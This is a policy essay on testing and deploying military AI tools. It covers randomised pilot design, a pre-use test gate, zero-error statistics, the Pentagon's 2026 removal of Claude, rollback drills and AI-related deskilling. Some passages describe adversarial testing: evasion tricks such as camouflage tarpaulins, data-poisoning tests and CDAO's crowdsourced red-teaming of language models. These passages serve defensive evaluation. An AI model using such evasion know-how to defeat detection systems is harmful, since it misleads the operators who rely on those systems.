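Now suppose the Army gives the software to 12 whole teams and leaves the other 12 without it. This would be much less informative, though it looks tidier, because some teams are better than others. The intra-team correlation measures the share of all the variation that comes from differences between teams. With an average miss rate of 20%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that individual teams typically differ from the average by five or six percentage points, which is more than the effect the Army is looking for. With only 12 teams on each side, the better teams may end up on the same side by chance.

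More video does not solve this problem, because it only gives more precise measurements of the same 12 teams. If each team contributes *m* vehicles, the effective sample per arm is 12*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.02). The effective sample is the number of independent vehicles that would be equally informative.

| Vehicles per team | Vehicles per arm | Effective sample per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 456 | 262 |
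| 75 | 900 | 363 |
| 200 | 2,400 | 482 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 572 |
| No limit | No limit | 600 |

However much video the Army collects, its effective sample size cannot exceed 12 ÷ 0.02 = 600, and it needs 900. The chance of detecting a real fall to 15% therefore never rises above about 63%.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick way to check whether a trial has too few groups, however large each group is. The number of groups per arm must be larger than the sample needed under individual assignment multiplied by the correlation. Here that product is 900 × 0.02 = 18, and there are only 12 teams. The paper's example is a planned trial of whether support workers could raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 40 teams of midwives, 20 per arm. With a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team were enough, but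 with 0.07 no number of women would have been enough, and the smallest increase the trial could reliably detect was 12 percentage points.

If the Army had to assign whole teams, it could look for more of them. With 24 teams per arm, 147 vehicles per team would be enough. It could also have the two halves swap after six weeks, or stagger the start, so that every team works both with and without the tool and lasting differences between teams largely cancel out. A few weeks of baseline data would show whether 0.02 is a reasonable guess.

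### The objection that war allows no experiments

Random assignment is possible in a war as well as in a peacetime office, though officers may doubt it. *Amelioration of Acute Sequelae of Blast Induced Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a small trial at a forward field hospital in Iraq. The researchers randomly assigned 81 US service members with mild brain injuries from explosions to receive either a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff knew which. After seven days, patients on the drug were significantly more likely to be free of symptoms.

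The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was at least as urgent. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015) describes how health workers in Guinea traced the contacts of each new patient and randomly assigned each group of contacts, or ring, to receive a trial vaccine either at once or 21 days later. Everyone eligible was to be offered the vaccine. According to Phil Krause's *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*, no cases occurred after day 10 among people vaccinated at once, while the delayed group had ten cases. The trial missed the statistical threshold its designers had set, although several analyses pointed to substantial protection. Earlier trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone had produced very little evidence because of logistics and the fading epidemic. Experiments in an emergency can therefore fail, and a simple design that fits the work already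 under way is the most likely to succeed.

Krause explains that the delay was acceptable because no safe and effective licensed vaccine existed yet. The same reasoning applies to an unproven AI tool. When an analyst reviews a clip by eye, the patrol gets the same analysis it gets today, and until the comparison is done, nobody knows whether the tool's boxes would make that analysis better or worse.

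Military units are in some ways easier to study than civilians because they are numerous, similar and used to following a schedule. *The Effect of a Combined Mindfulness and Yoga Intervention* compared 20 platoons that received the new program with 20 that kept the usual training, all in US Army basic training in late 2020. If the Army could run this comparison for a mindfulness and yoga program during a pandemic, it could probably run a similar one for an AI tool.

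The objection holds in some situations. In the first days of a campaign, a headquarters shouldn't withhold a warning from half its units to see what happens. An enemy also adapts within weeks, unlike a disease, so a result from spring may be out of date by autumn. But most military work is routine, even in wartime. And when a new tool is scarce, as the mine-resistant trucks were in Iraq, somebody has to decide who gets it first. If units need it equally, drawing lots is as fair as any other method, and it produces a comparison with little extra work.

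If the Army can't spare a reviewer for four weeks, it can run a smaller version of the test in about one. It would still use the coin toss but review only 110 clips, fewer than five per team, containing about 550 vehicles. Setting up the coin toss takes one person half a day, and watching the 18 hours of video twice takes one outside reviewer a working week. The smaller test can detect a fall in misses from 20% to 10% but not to 15%, so it is a fair test for a company that promises to transform the analysts' work.

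## The tests to pass before first operational use

The coin-toss comparison can show whether the boxes help, but it begins only once analysts are writing real reports with them. Before that, the software should pass an entry gate, a short series of tests required before a tool's first use in real operations. These tests have to catch the serious faults that a few people could find in a few weeks, but they don't have to show that the software is good.

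This is the gate for the invented pilot. The times are rough estimates for software of this size.

| Test | What it catches | Time and people | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security check | Open access, missing logs, unvetted components | Two people, three days | An account without clearance opens restricted video, and the log shows nothing |
| The unit's own recent data | Software that learned from other terrain or other cameras | One reviewer, five days | The company advertises 5% misses, but the software misses 40% on the teams' video |
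| Degraded conditions | Faults that appear in rain, under jamming, with decoys or with missing data | Two people, four days | The video link freezes and the screen shows an empty road, without a warning |
| Ordinary users | Confusing controls, too much trust | Four analysts and an observer, three days | Analysts accept boxes that are plainly wrong |
| Hostile test | Tricks that an enemy could use | Three people, five days | A patterned tarpaulin makes a truck vanish from the results |

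Running the tests one after another takes four working weeks and about 50 person-days. Someone should write down the pass mark for each test before it starts, for the same reason that the pilot's plan needs a threshold.

### Running the five tests

The security check comes first because every later test uses real video. Two people log in with accounts that should not have access to certain clips, try to open them, and check whether the log recorded the attempt. They also list the software's outside components and watch where it sends data. The Army's 2025 command-and-control prototype would have failed this check. Passing it does not replace the authority to operate, which takes much longer to get. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely need three to six months or more to grant one. Army approval for an office network does not carry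 over to equipment in the field.

For the test on recent data, a reviewer from outside the teams takes 100 clips from the past month and marks every vehicle. The reviewer keeps the clips from the company, because a developer who has seen them can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI, requires an independent data set of this kind. It must be hidden from the developers, share no examples with the data they used, and contain unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones. The test should run on the teams' own laptops, because companies sometimes compress a model to fit a smaller computer, and that can change its results.

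The pass mark here can be fairly loose, because software that misses more vehicles than the analysts do could still help them. If the software misses 30% of vehicles, analysts miss 20% by eye, and the two sets of misses are independent, only 6% of vehicles escape both. The true figure would be higher because half-hidden trucks are hard for both to spot. If the software misses 40% or more, the Army should send it back.

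Most of the degraded conditions can be tested without a test range. Two people can delete or blur frames in the stored clips, cut the link halfway through, and pick out clips with rain or dust. Testing with decoys takes a day outdoors with some inflatable trucks. Testing is harder for large weapons programs, and DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more jammers and for mock enemy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys.

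Accuracy will drop in bad conditions, as Maven's did in bad weather, and a drop alone is no reason to fail the software. It fails if accuracy collapses without an on-screen warning to the analyst. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires developers to show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the conditions it was built for.

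The trial with ordinary users can reuse the software's mistakes from the earlier tests. An observer gives four analysts 40 clips on a normal shift, including ten that the software is known to get wrong, and counts how many of those errors they correct. If they correct only two, an afternoon of training may be a better remedy than new software. The American manual likewise requires testers to evaluate whether users recognize and react to unexpected behavior. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developers' tests, adds "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies.

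A system with good laboratory scores still needs this trial. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that a system's technical measures may not correlate with its performance in operations. After a day with a prototype, the special operators in Somalia who disconnected the first Maven software could have told its developers that it would not work well in operations.

The hostile testers come last, so they don't spend time on faults a simpler test would have found. They should not work for the company, and part of their pay should depend on the serious faults they find.

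### The 800 findings in military medicine

CDAO has tried a large adversarial test on tools not yet in use. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program invites many people to attack a system so that its owner learns the weak points first. An exercise in spring 2024 paid a bounty for findings. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the next exercise for CDAO, on military medicine, with help from the Defense Health Agency (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025).

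More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models in two possible uses: summarizing clinical notes and running a medical advice chatbot. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

The 800 findings come to about four per participant, but it is hard to say whether that is a lot without knowing how many prompts they tried. The models did badly on two in five prompts if the participants tried 2,000, but on only one in 250 if they tried 200,000. The count also grows with the number of people searching, and several of them may have found the same fault. The 800 is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether the chatbot is safe enough for patients.

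Each finding is still useful on its own. A doctor can notice that a summary left out an allergy, which a security specialist might easily miss, and each such case can become a test for the next model. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that CDAO intended to build reusable test data from the exercise. The vehicle pilot can do the same on a small scale by paying two drone analysts and someone whose job is hiding vehicles.

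### What official guidance requires

The official documents cover most of this gate, but in pieces and with very different force.

The Pentagon's manual applies to AI-enabled systems on all the standard buying routes and concentrates on software that learns from labeled examples, as the vehicle software does. It is strong on testing whether systems survive attack. It requires tests for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input so that the model misreads it. But the manual explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil, the department's most widely used AI tools.

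CDAO partly filled that gap two days after the manual took effect. Its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced 33 tools for the particular risks of generative AI and a guide that helps a project decide whether it needs generative AI at all. That guide could save an office from testing a chatbot for a job that a search box does better. In May of the same year, CDAO (2024) had presented four frameworks, for testing the model alone, the people who work with it, the system around it and its use in operations. The toolkit and the frameworks can give an office good questions to ask, but CDAO calls the toolkit a "technical resource", and neither requires anyone to stop when the answers are bad.

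JSP 936 comes closer to a gate because it separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. A separate team must have its own data to verify the model. Developers must involve users in testing and analyze any differences between the test environment and the real one. The security analysis must consider an enemy who feeds the system misleading inputs, though the directive does not necessarily require testers to attempt such an attack. Its cover note softens these requirements by calling the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

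Some of these may no longer apply. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 listed testing among the "blockers". It did not cancel the test manuals, but the Department of War ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, so it is unclear whether the toolkit and the frameworks still apply, even where CDAO still posts them. The memo also ordered a new set of benchmarks for "model objectivity". These are meant to exclude models with ideological tuning and do not measure whether a model can do an operational task such as finding a truck.

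| Document | Standing after January 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Pentagon test manual | Courtney treated it as current in April, but DOT&E had announced an overhaul of test manuals in March |
| CDAO's frameworks and generative AI toolkit | Advice, subject to the order to align guidance with the memo |
| "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction | In force since 8 September 2026 |
| JSP 936 | Britain's principal AI policy framework for defense |

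In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals but does not say what will replace them. A program office should therefore check the manual's status on the Pentagon's directives website before relying on any paragraph in it. The department still has testing rules, and on 25 February 2026, less than seven weeks after the memo, it issued a new manual for developers' cyber tests. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, describes the new manual as covering all the department's systems.

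The clearest current rule on first use is in the instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which the Pentagon's chief information officer signed on 31 August 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) mostly covers the instruction's rules on code written with the help of AI, but it also reports that the military services and defense agencies must determine the risks of each AI-enabled capability. Before deployment, they must verify that its performance benchmarks and risk mitigation are sufficient, and they must monitor the benchmarks during use. The organization that wants the tool also judges what is sufficient, so a lenient one can set itself an easy test.

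Britain's Ministry of Defence still treats JSP 936 as its main AI policy, but teams have trouble applying it. Cockburn and Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The US has the same problem. The manual doesn't specify how many trials to run, and Courtney complains that each service's testers set their own sample sizes and standards for sufficient evidence. One service's certification of a model carries no formal weight with another.

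### What a clean test proves

Some of this can be calculated. The hypothetical software draws boxes and labels each vehicle as civilian or military. Its worst error is to label an ambulance as military. The pilot keeps the software's reports out of targeting, but a wrong label could remain in a database after that rule ends.

Suppose the software labels *n* ambulances and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time:

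(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the highest plausible error rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*. For a rate of 1%, the exact formula gives 298.1, so the Army needs 299 ambulances without a single error to exclude a higher rate.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error is allowed |
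| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A demonstration with 20 perfect results is compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. Even 299 perfect results are compatible with a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 20 wrong labels if the teams film 2,000 ambulances during the pilot.

The zero-error rule can also reject good software. A product with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a 26% chance of failing because it makes at least one mistake in 299 trials. If the Army uses 473 ambulances and allows one error, the same product fails only about 8% of the time, and the protection against bad software stays the same. The Army has to choose between these rules before the test. A company that is allowed to repeat the test until it passes will eventually pass.

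The trials must also be independent. If the 299 pictures show only 30 ambulances, about ten times each, and the software treats every picture of the same ambulance alike, the Army in effect has 30 trials and can rule out only rates above roughly 10%. Ambulances are rare, so the Army will be tempted to reuse the same ones. It can instead search older video, borrow clips from other units or film its own ambulances. JSP 936 warns that synthetic pictures need checking because a model can pick up on features that a person would not.

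The guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose all 299 clips come from clear days, when the software recognizes an ambulance by the cross on its roof. On clear days it gets 0.2% wrong, so it could well pass. In dust the cross is invisible and it gets 15% wrong. If a third of the ambulances during the pilot drive through dust, the overall error rate is

⅔ × 0.2% + ⅓ × 15% ≈ 5%

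The Army would get about 100 wrong labels in 2,000 sightings, although the test had suggested fewer than 20. Another 30,000 clips from clear days would not have exposed the fault, while 30 clips recorded in dust would have had a 99% chance of exposing it. Dividing a test among the conditions the unit expects is usually better than adding trials in the easiest one, even though 30 dusty clips labeled without error would rule out only error rates above about 10% in dust.

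An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, for example by painting crosses on troop carriers. A test sample drawn from past video won't include tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet, so the gate includes people who try to invent them first.

The acceptable error rate need not be 1%. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the risk from AI is no greater than the risk from the people or technology it replaces. If analysts working by eye mislabel 3% of ambulances, 99 trials without an error are enough to show that the software is probably better. That standard seems reasonable for traffic reports, but it would be a poor one for targeting, where a planner may see thousands of labels a day and have little time to question any of them.

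### When the test is older than the model

The best objection to requiring tests before first use is that the results go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use because the data, the enemy or the task has changed. Four weeks of testing would also take up almost all of the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model.

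Delay also does harm in the invented pilot. Suppose the 24 teams see 1,000 vehicles a day. If the software cuts misses from 20% to 15%, the teams miss 1,400 more vehicles during a 28-day wait than they would have with it. Now suppose the software has a basic fault that raises misses to 30%, and nobody notices during a 90-day pilot in which half the clips have boxes. The teams then miss 4,500 more vehicles than they would have without it. Even if the 28-day gate always catches the fault, it is worth the wait only if the chance of such a fault is above 24%. A two-day gate that caught the same fault would be worth it above about 2%.

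This calculation leaves out harms such as leaked video and mislabeled ambulances, and a single case of either could matter more than thousands of missed trucks. On the other hand, somebody might notice a bad fault within a week and switch the software off. Still, the calculation suggests that a long gate is hard to justify for a tool whose errors people can correct, and that having no gate is even harder to justify.

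The delay can also be much shorter than four weeks. The Army can run the other tests on stored video and an isolated computer during the months the software waits for its authority to operate, and tests that finish within that wait add no delay. Courtney notes that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up AI sandboxes, which are separate environments for this kind of work.

Some parts of the pre-use tests stay useful longer than others. A result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next, although it may, as the Army learned in 2003 from Patriot's known misclassifications. The marked clips, the list of tricks and the knowledge of how analysts misread the screen remain useful, and a computer can run the clips through the next version in an afternoon. Missing logs and confusing controls have little to do with the model.

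The shortest version of these tests that is still useful to the Army takes three people two days. On the first day, someone from outside the program asks the security officer who can open the video and where the software records it, then collects clips of 29 different ambulances, ten of them in the worst weather available. On the second day, two ordinary analysts work through the clips with the software, and all three people spend the afternoon trying to fool it. A run with no errors rules out only error rates above 10%, but software that gets one ambulance in five wrong would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

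## Building and rehearsing the way back

An organization needs to prepare for more than an AI tool's failure, because it may have to remove software that passes its tests. The Pentagon removed Claude from its networks in 2026 because it could not agree with Anthropic on contract terms. Vendors also go bankrupt, get bought or retire the version everybody uses.

A rollback depends on five layers, and one bad layer can hold up all the others.

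| Layer | What to keep | Sign that the layer has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | The last version that worked, installed and ready to start | Nobody has started it for a month, or it can't open files the newer version saved |
| Data | Outputs, prompts and descriptions of automated tasks, exported in open formats | An exported report opens only in the vendor's product |
| People | Staff who do some of the work without the tool every week | They make more errors without the tool than they did before the pilot |
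| Contract | A notice period during which the service continues, and a second supplier | The second supplier has no approval for the network where the work happens |
| Organization | Old systems, accounts and posts, until the decision on wider use | Somebody has canceled a license or reassigned a post before the pilot's end date |

### Seven months to remove one model

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was the only one of the four companies' models available on classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

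The two sides disagreed about who may limit the military's use of a model, not about errors in Claude's output. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and said that a vendor who restricts lawful use inserts itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, concerned broad areas of use "and not operational decision-making". *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports both statements.

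On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military got six months to phase out Claude.

People who knew the systems expected replacing them to be slow. In mid-March Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new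 system replaces an existing one. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude at the start of March. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how 25 "power users" in five theater commands tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. A senior official said the users had resisted the alternatives less than expected, but gave no metrics or rankings. Heavy users quickly find a model's weak points, but they may cope with them better than an ordinary officer would. If they knew which model they were using, their opinion of the dispute could have influenced their ratings. The tests ran on a platform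 separate from Maven, so they could not show whether a replacement would work inside Maven, where the military relied on Claude most heavily.

In May the department announced agreements with several other companies for classified work. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, a federal judge struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but the removal continued. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained in September that the department had designated Anthropic under two laws and the judge had ruled on only one. An appeals court then upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

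Michael also told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of September. It isn't clear whether the 90% refers to systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth of a migration is often the hardest. Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but in late May Bloomberg still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran. Both accounts can be true if the switch came in early summer. An investigator would need the exact date to determine which model helped with a particular decision.

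On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The department had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of so many systems.

Seven months is faster than Saunders's estimate, and the department deserves some credit for that. But it had an order from the top and competitors ready to replace Claude, as well as two unusual advantages. The war gave everyone a reason to hurry, and Claude was fairly easy to separate from other software. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not set off a weapon. An AI agent that acts on its own in a dozen databases will probably be harder for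 a pilot manager to remove.

### Replacing the model, then everything built on it

Palantir could easily replace the model itself, and a source close to the company told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it had to rebuild parts of its software, according to Reuters. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

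Exporting these prompts in an open format is necessary but not enough, because the 25 testers found that models answered the same prompt differently and that they got better results by changing the prompt for each model. An office should therefore store each prompt with a sentence on its purpose and a few sample inputs with correct answers. Someone can then adapt the prompt to another model and check the result in about an hour, even if its author has left.

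In the invented vehicle pilot, the software saves every box as plain text, with its time and position in the picture, and never changes the original video. The team's reports must open in the old viewer, which one analyst can check in ten minutes by opening last week's reports on a computer without the new software. The Army also keeps the previous version of the vehicle software installed. If an update goes wrong, the teams can return to that version without giving up the boxes altogether.

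It also makes sense to save the version being withdrawn. Contractors told Reuters they were wondering whether to remove Claude in a way that would allow a quick return. The question was reasonable because the two court rulings, less than a month apart, went in opposite directions. Storing old workflows takes very few resources, but delaying the removal in the hope of a settlement can leave an office with six months' work to do in the last few weeks if no settlement comes.

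### Whether people can still do the work

After losing access to Claude, some staff returned to doing its tasks by hand. An official told Reuters that people were now searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. It probably was, but these offices still had a fallback because somebody there knew which data to look for and how to search it.

Some offices are deliberately giving up the ability to work without AI. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants people to learn a new skill, and the rule will probably work. But the office no longer produces anything without AI, so nobody there will notice if the old skill disappears.

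Changing models creates a different problem. Operators learn which of a model's answers need a second look, and Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. A unit that changes models should check outputs for the first few weeks as closely as it did when its first model arrived.

The best-known measurement of how experts perform when their AI is off comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The task is similar to an analyst's search for vehicles in drone video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centers that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. After that, whether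 the AI was on depended on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined with the AI off. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

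Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest at the start, which also happens when unusually good results return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

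Even if the AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose their ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the AI. That would be easier to fix than lost skill, because people can recover their attention faster than they can relearn a skill.

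*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond the Polish result, which it called an early signal. A Norwegian trial has since produced contrary evidence. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

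| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimeters, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. But the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss, and the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Because the AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied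 on it.

A study of 32 doctors can't show how quickly drone analysts will lose skill, or whether they will lose any. But the Polish figures illustrate how the coin-toss comparison can overrate a tool if people look less carefully without it. Before the doctors had the AI, their detection rate was 28.4%. After it arrived, the rate was 25.3% in examinations with it and 22.4% in examinations without it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that the AI helped, though both were below the original rate. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

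The same could happen in the vehicle pilot. Suppose the analysts missed 20% of vehicles before the pilot, and during it they miss 26% by eye and 20% with the boxes. The coin toss then shows that the software cuts misses by six percentage points, which would meet a threshold set five points below the current by-eye rate. Yet the teams would be no better than before the Army paid for anything. The rate from before the pilot would reveal the rise in by-eye misses, but not whether the analysts or the dust caused it.

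### A second supplier that can start

Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute, and added that this dependence would also have hurt if the model had fallen behind its competitors. A senior official made a similar point to Reuters about developers frustrated at losing Claude Code. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it did not depend on a single vendor of language models for any of its work.

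A second supplier helps only if it is approved for the same network. OpenAI, Google and xAI all had defense contracts before the dispute, but none could immediately take over the classified work. Getting authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or more, so an organization should start the second supplier's approval when it starts the pilot. In the vehicle pilot, the Army can run a competing product on the 100 clips from the entry gate and begin that product's security review without buying a license. This takes perhaps a week's work at the start, plus whatever the security office needs.

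Michael now presents the change as an improvement. He said soldiers using Maven like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and find Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since models improved between March and September. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, the contractor was defending familiar tools, and neither offered a measurement. With several approved models on one network, the department could run the same tasks through all of them and publish at least the ranking.

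Having several suppliers doesn't protect against a problem that affects all of them. If a unit loses its connection to the cloud, or a commander bars AI from a certain kind of decision, switching to another supplier's model won't help.

The contract should also contain exit terms. The most important one requires the vendor to keep the service running for a fixed time after either side gives notice. For a 90-day pilot, 30 days is probably enough. Amodei said that Anthropic had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon and did not want troops to lose important tools in the middle of major combat. That was helpful, but a customer should not have to depend on a vendor's goodwill during a dispute. The terms should also state who pays for moving the work and give the customer the right to take its data.

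### The systems Maven replaced

Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data. This ends the copying by hand and lets the department stop paying for several programs that all need updates, security patches and trained operators.

Turning off an old system also removes the fallback. Replacing Claude inside Maven left Maven in place, so planners kept their maps, target lists and accounts. If the military had to replace Maven, because of a serious security flaw or a dispute with Palantir, it would have to get most of those functions elsewhere. Once the old system is off, its accounts expire, its data gets out of date and its last experienced operator moves to another post. After a year or two, restarting it may be harder than buying something new.

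Keeping ten old systems forever would waste the money that Maven was supposed to save. It is sensible to keep them running, with up-to-date data, only until the organization decides whether to keep the new tool. If it does keep the tool, it can retire the old systems one by one, starting with those whose work people could most easily do by hand and ending with the one a headquarters would need in the first hours after a failure.

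Posts need the same protection. A manager who sees analysts finishing early will want to lend one of them to a busier office, and for a few weeks nothing will go wrong. In the vehicle pilot, nobody may reassign an analyst's post because of the software before day 90. The Army also keeps the old video viewer licensed for that period, so it pays for two viewers for three months and for some analysts' idle time. The pilot's budget should include these costs from the beginning.

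### 48 hours without the tool

A rollback drill, a planned period with the tool switched off, reveals problems that a list of five layers can miss, such as an old viewer that no longer starts. In the vehicle pilot, all 24 teams work without the software for 48 hours in week three. By then the analysts are used to the boxes, and other offices may have begun to depend on them, but any damage is still easy to repair.

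The coin toss already makes analysts review half their clips by eye, which keeps them in practice. It can't replace the drill, because the teams save time on the clips with boxes and may be spending it on the clips without them. Only a complete switch-off puts the whole workload back on the analysts.

The drill goes as follows:

1. The colonel warns the patrol planners, who rely on the reports, and then orders the switch-off at an hour the teams don't know in advance.
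2. A technician turns the software off. An observer records how long it takes until the last screen is free of boxes and every team has sent a report without them.
3. The teams review all their video by eye with the old viewer. The observer writes down everything that breaks, including other offices' software that was expecting the boxes.
4. After 48 hours, the technician turns the software back on and checks that it is the same version.
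5. An outside reviewer checks 110 randomly chosen clips from the drill, which takes about a week.

The colonel may end the drill early if a patrol is in danger or if unwatched video piles up for more than six hours. If the backlog ends the drill, the fallback has failed, and the colonel has learned this on a day the Army chose. The coin-toss comparison excludes clips from the drill because a coin toss did not decide how analysts reviewed them.

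At 1,000 vehicles a day, about 2,000 pass the cameras during the drill, and the reviewer's sample contains about 550 of them. Suppose the teams missed 26% of those, compared with 20% before the pilot. If their true miss rate were still 20%, the chance of seeing 26% or more in a sample this size would be well under 1%, even allowing for vehicles that appear together in one clip.

The Army should react before the measured rate reaches 26%, though, because if the true rate has risen to exactly 26%, about half of such samples will show less. A warning line at 24% would catch a rise to 26% about four times in five and give a false alarm about once in 40 drills. These figures assume that the Army measured the original 20% accurately.

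A rate of 26% can occur because the analysts have lost skill, the teams have lost staff, or the air is dustier. To tell these apart, the reviewer also checks the by-eye clips from the days just before the drill. This doesn't break the rule against calculating the pilot's result early, because the reviewer leaves out the clips with boxes.

| Misses by eye just before the drill | Misses during the drill | Likely cause | What to do |
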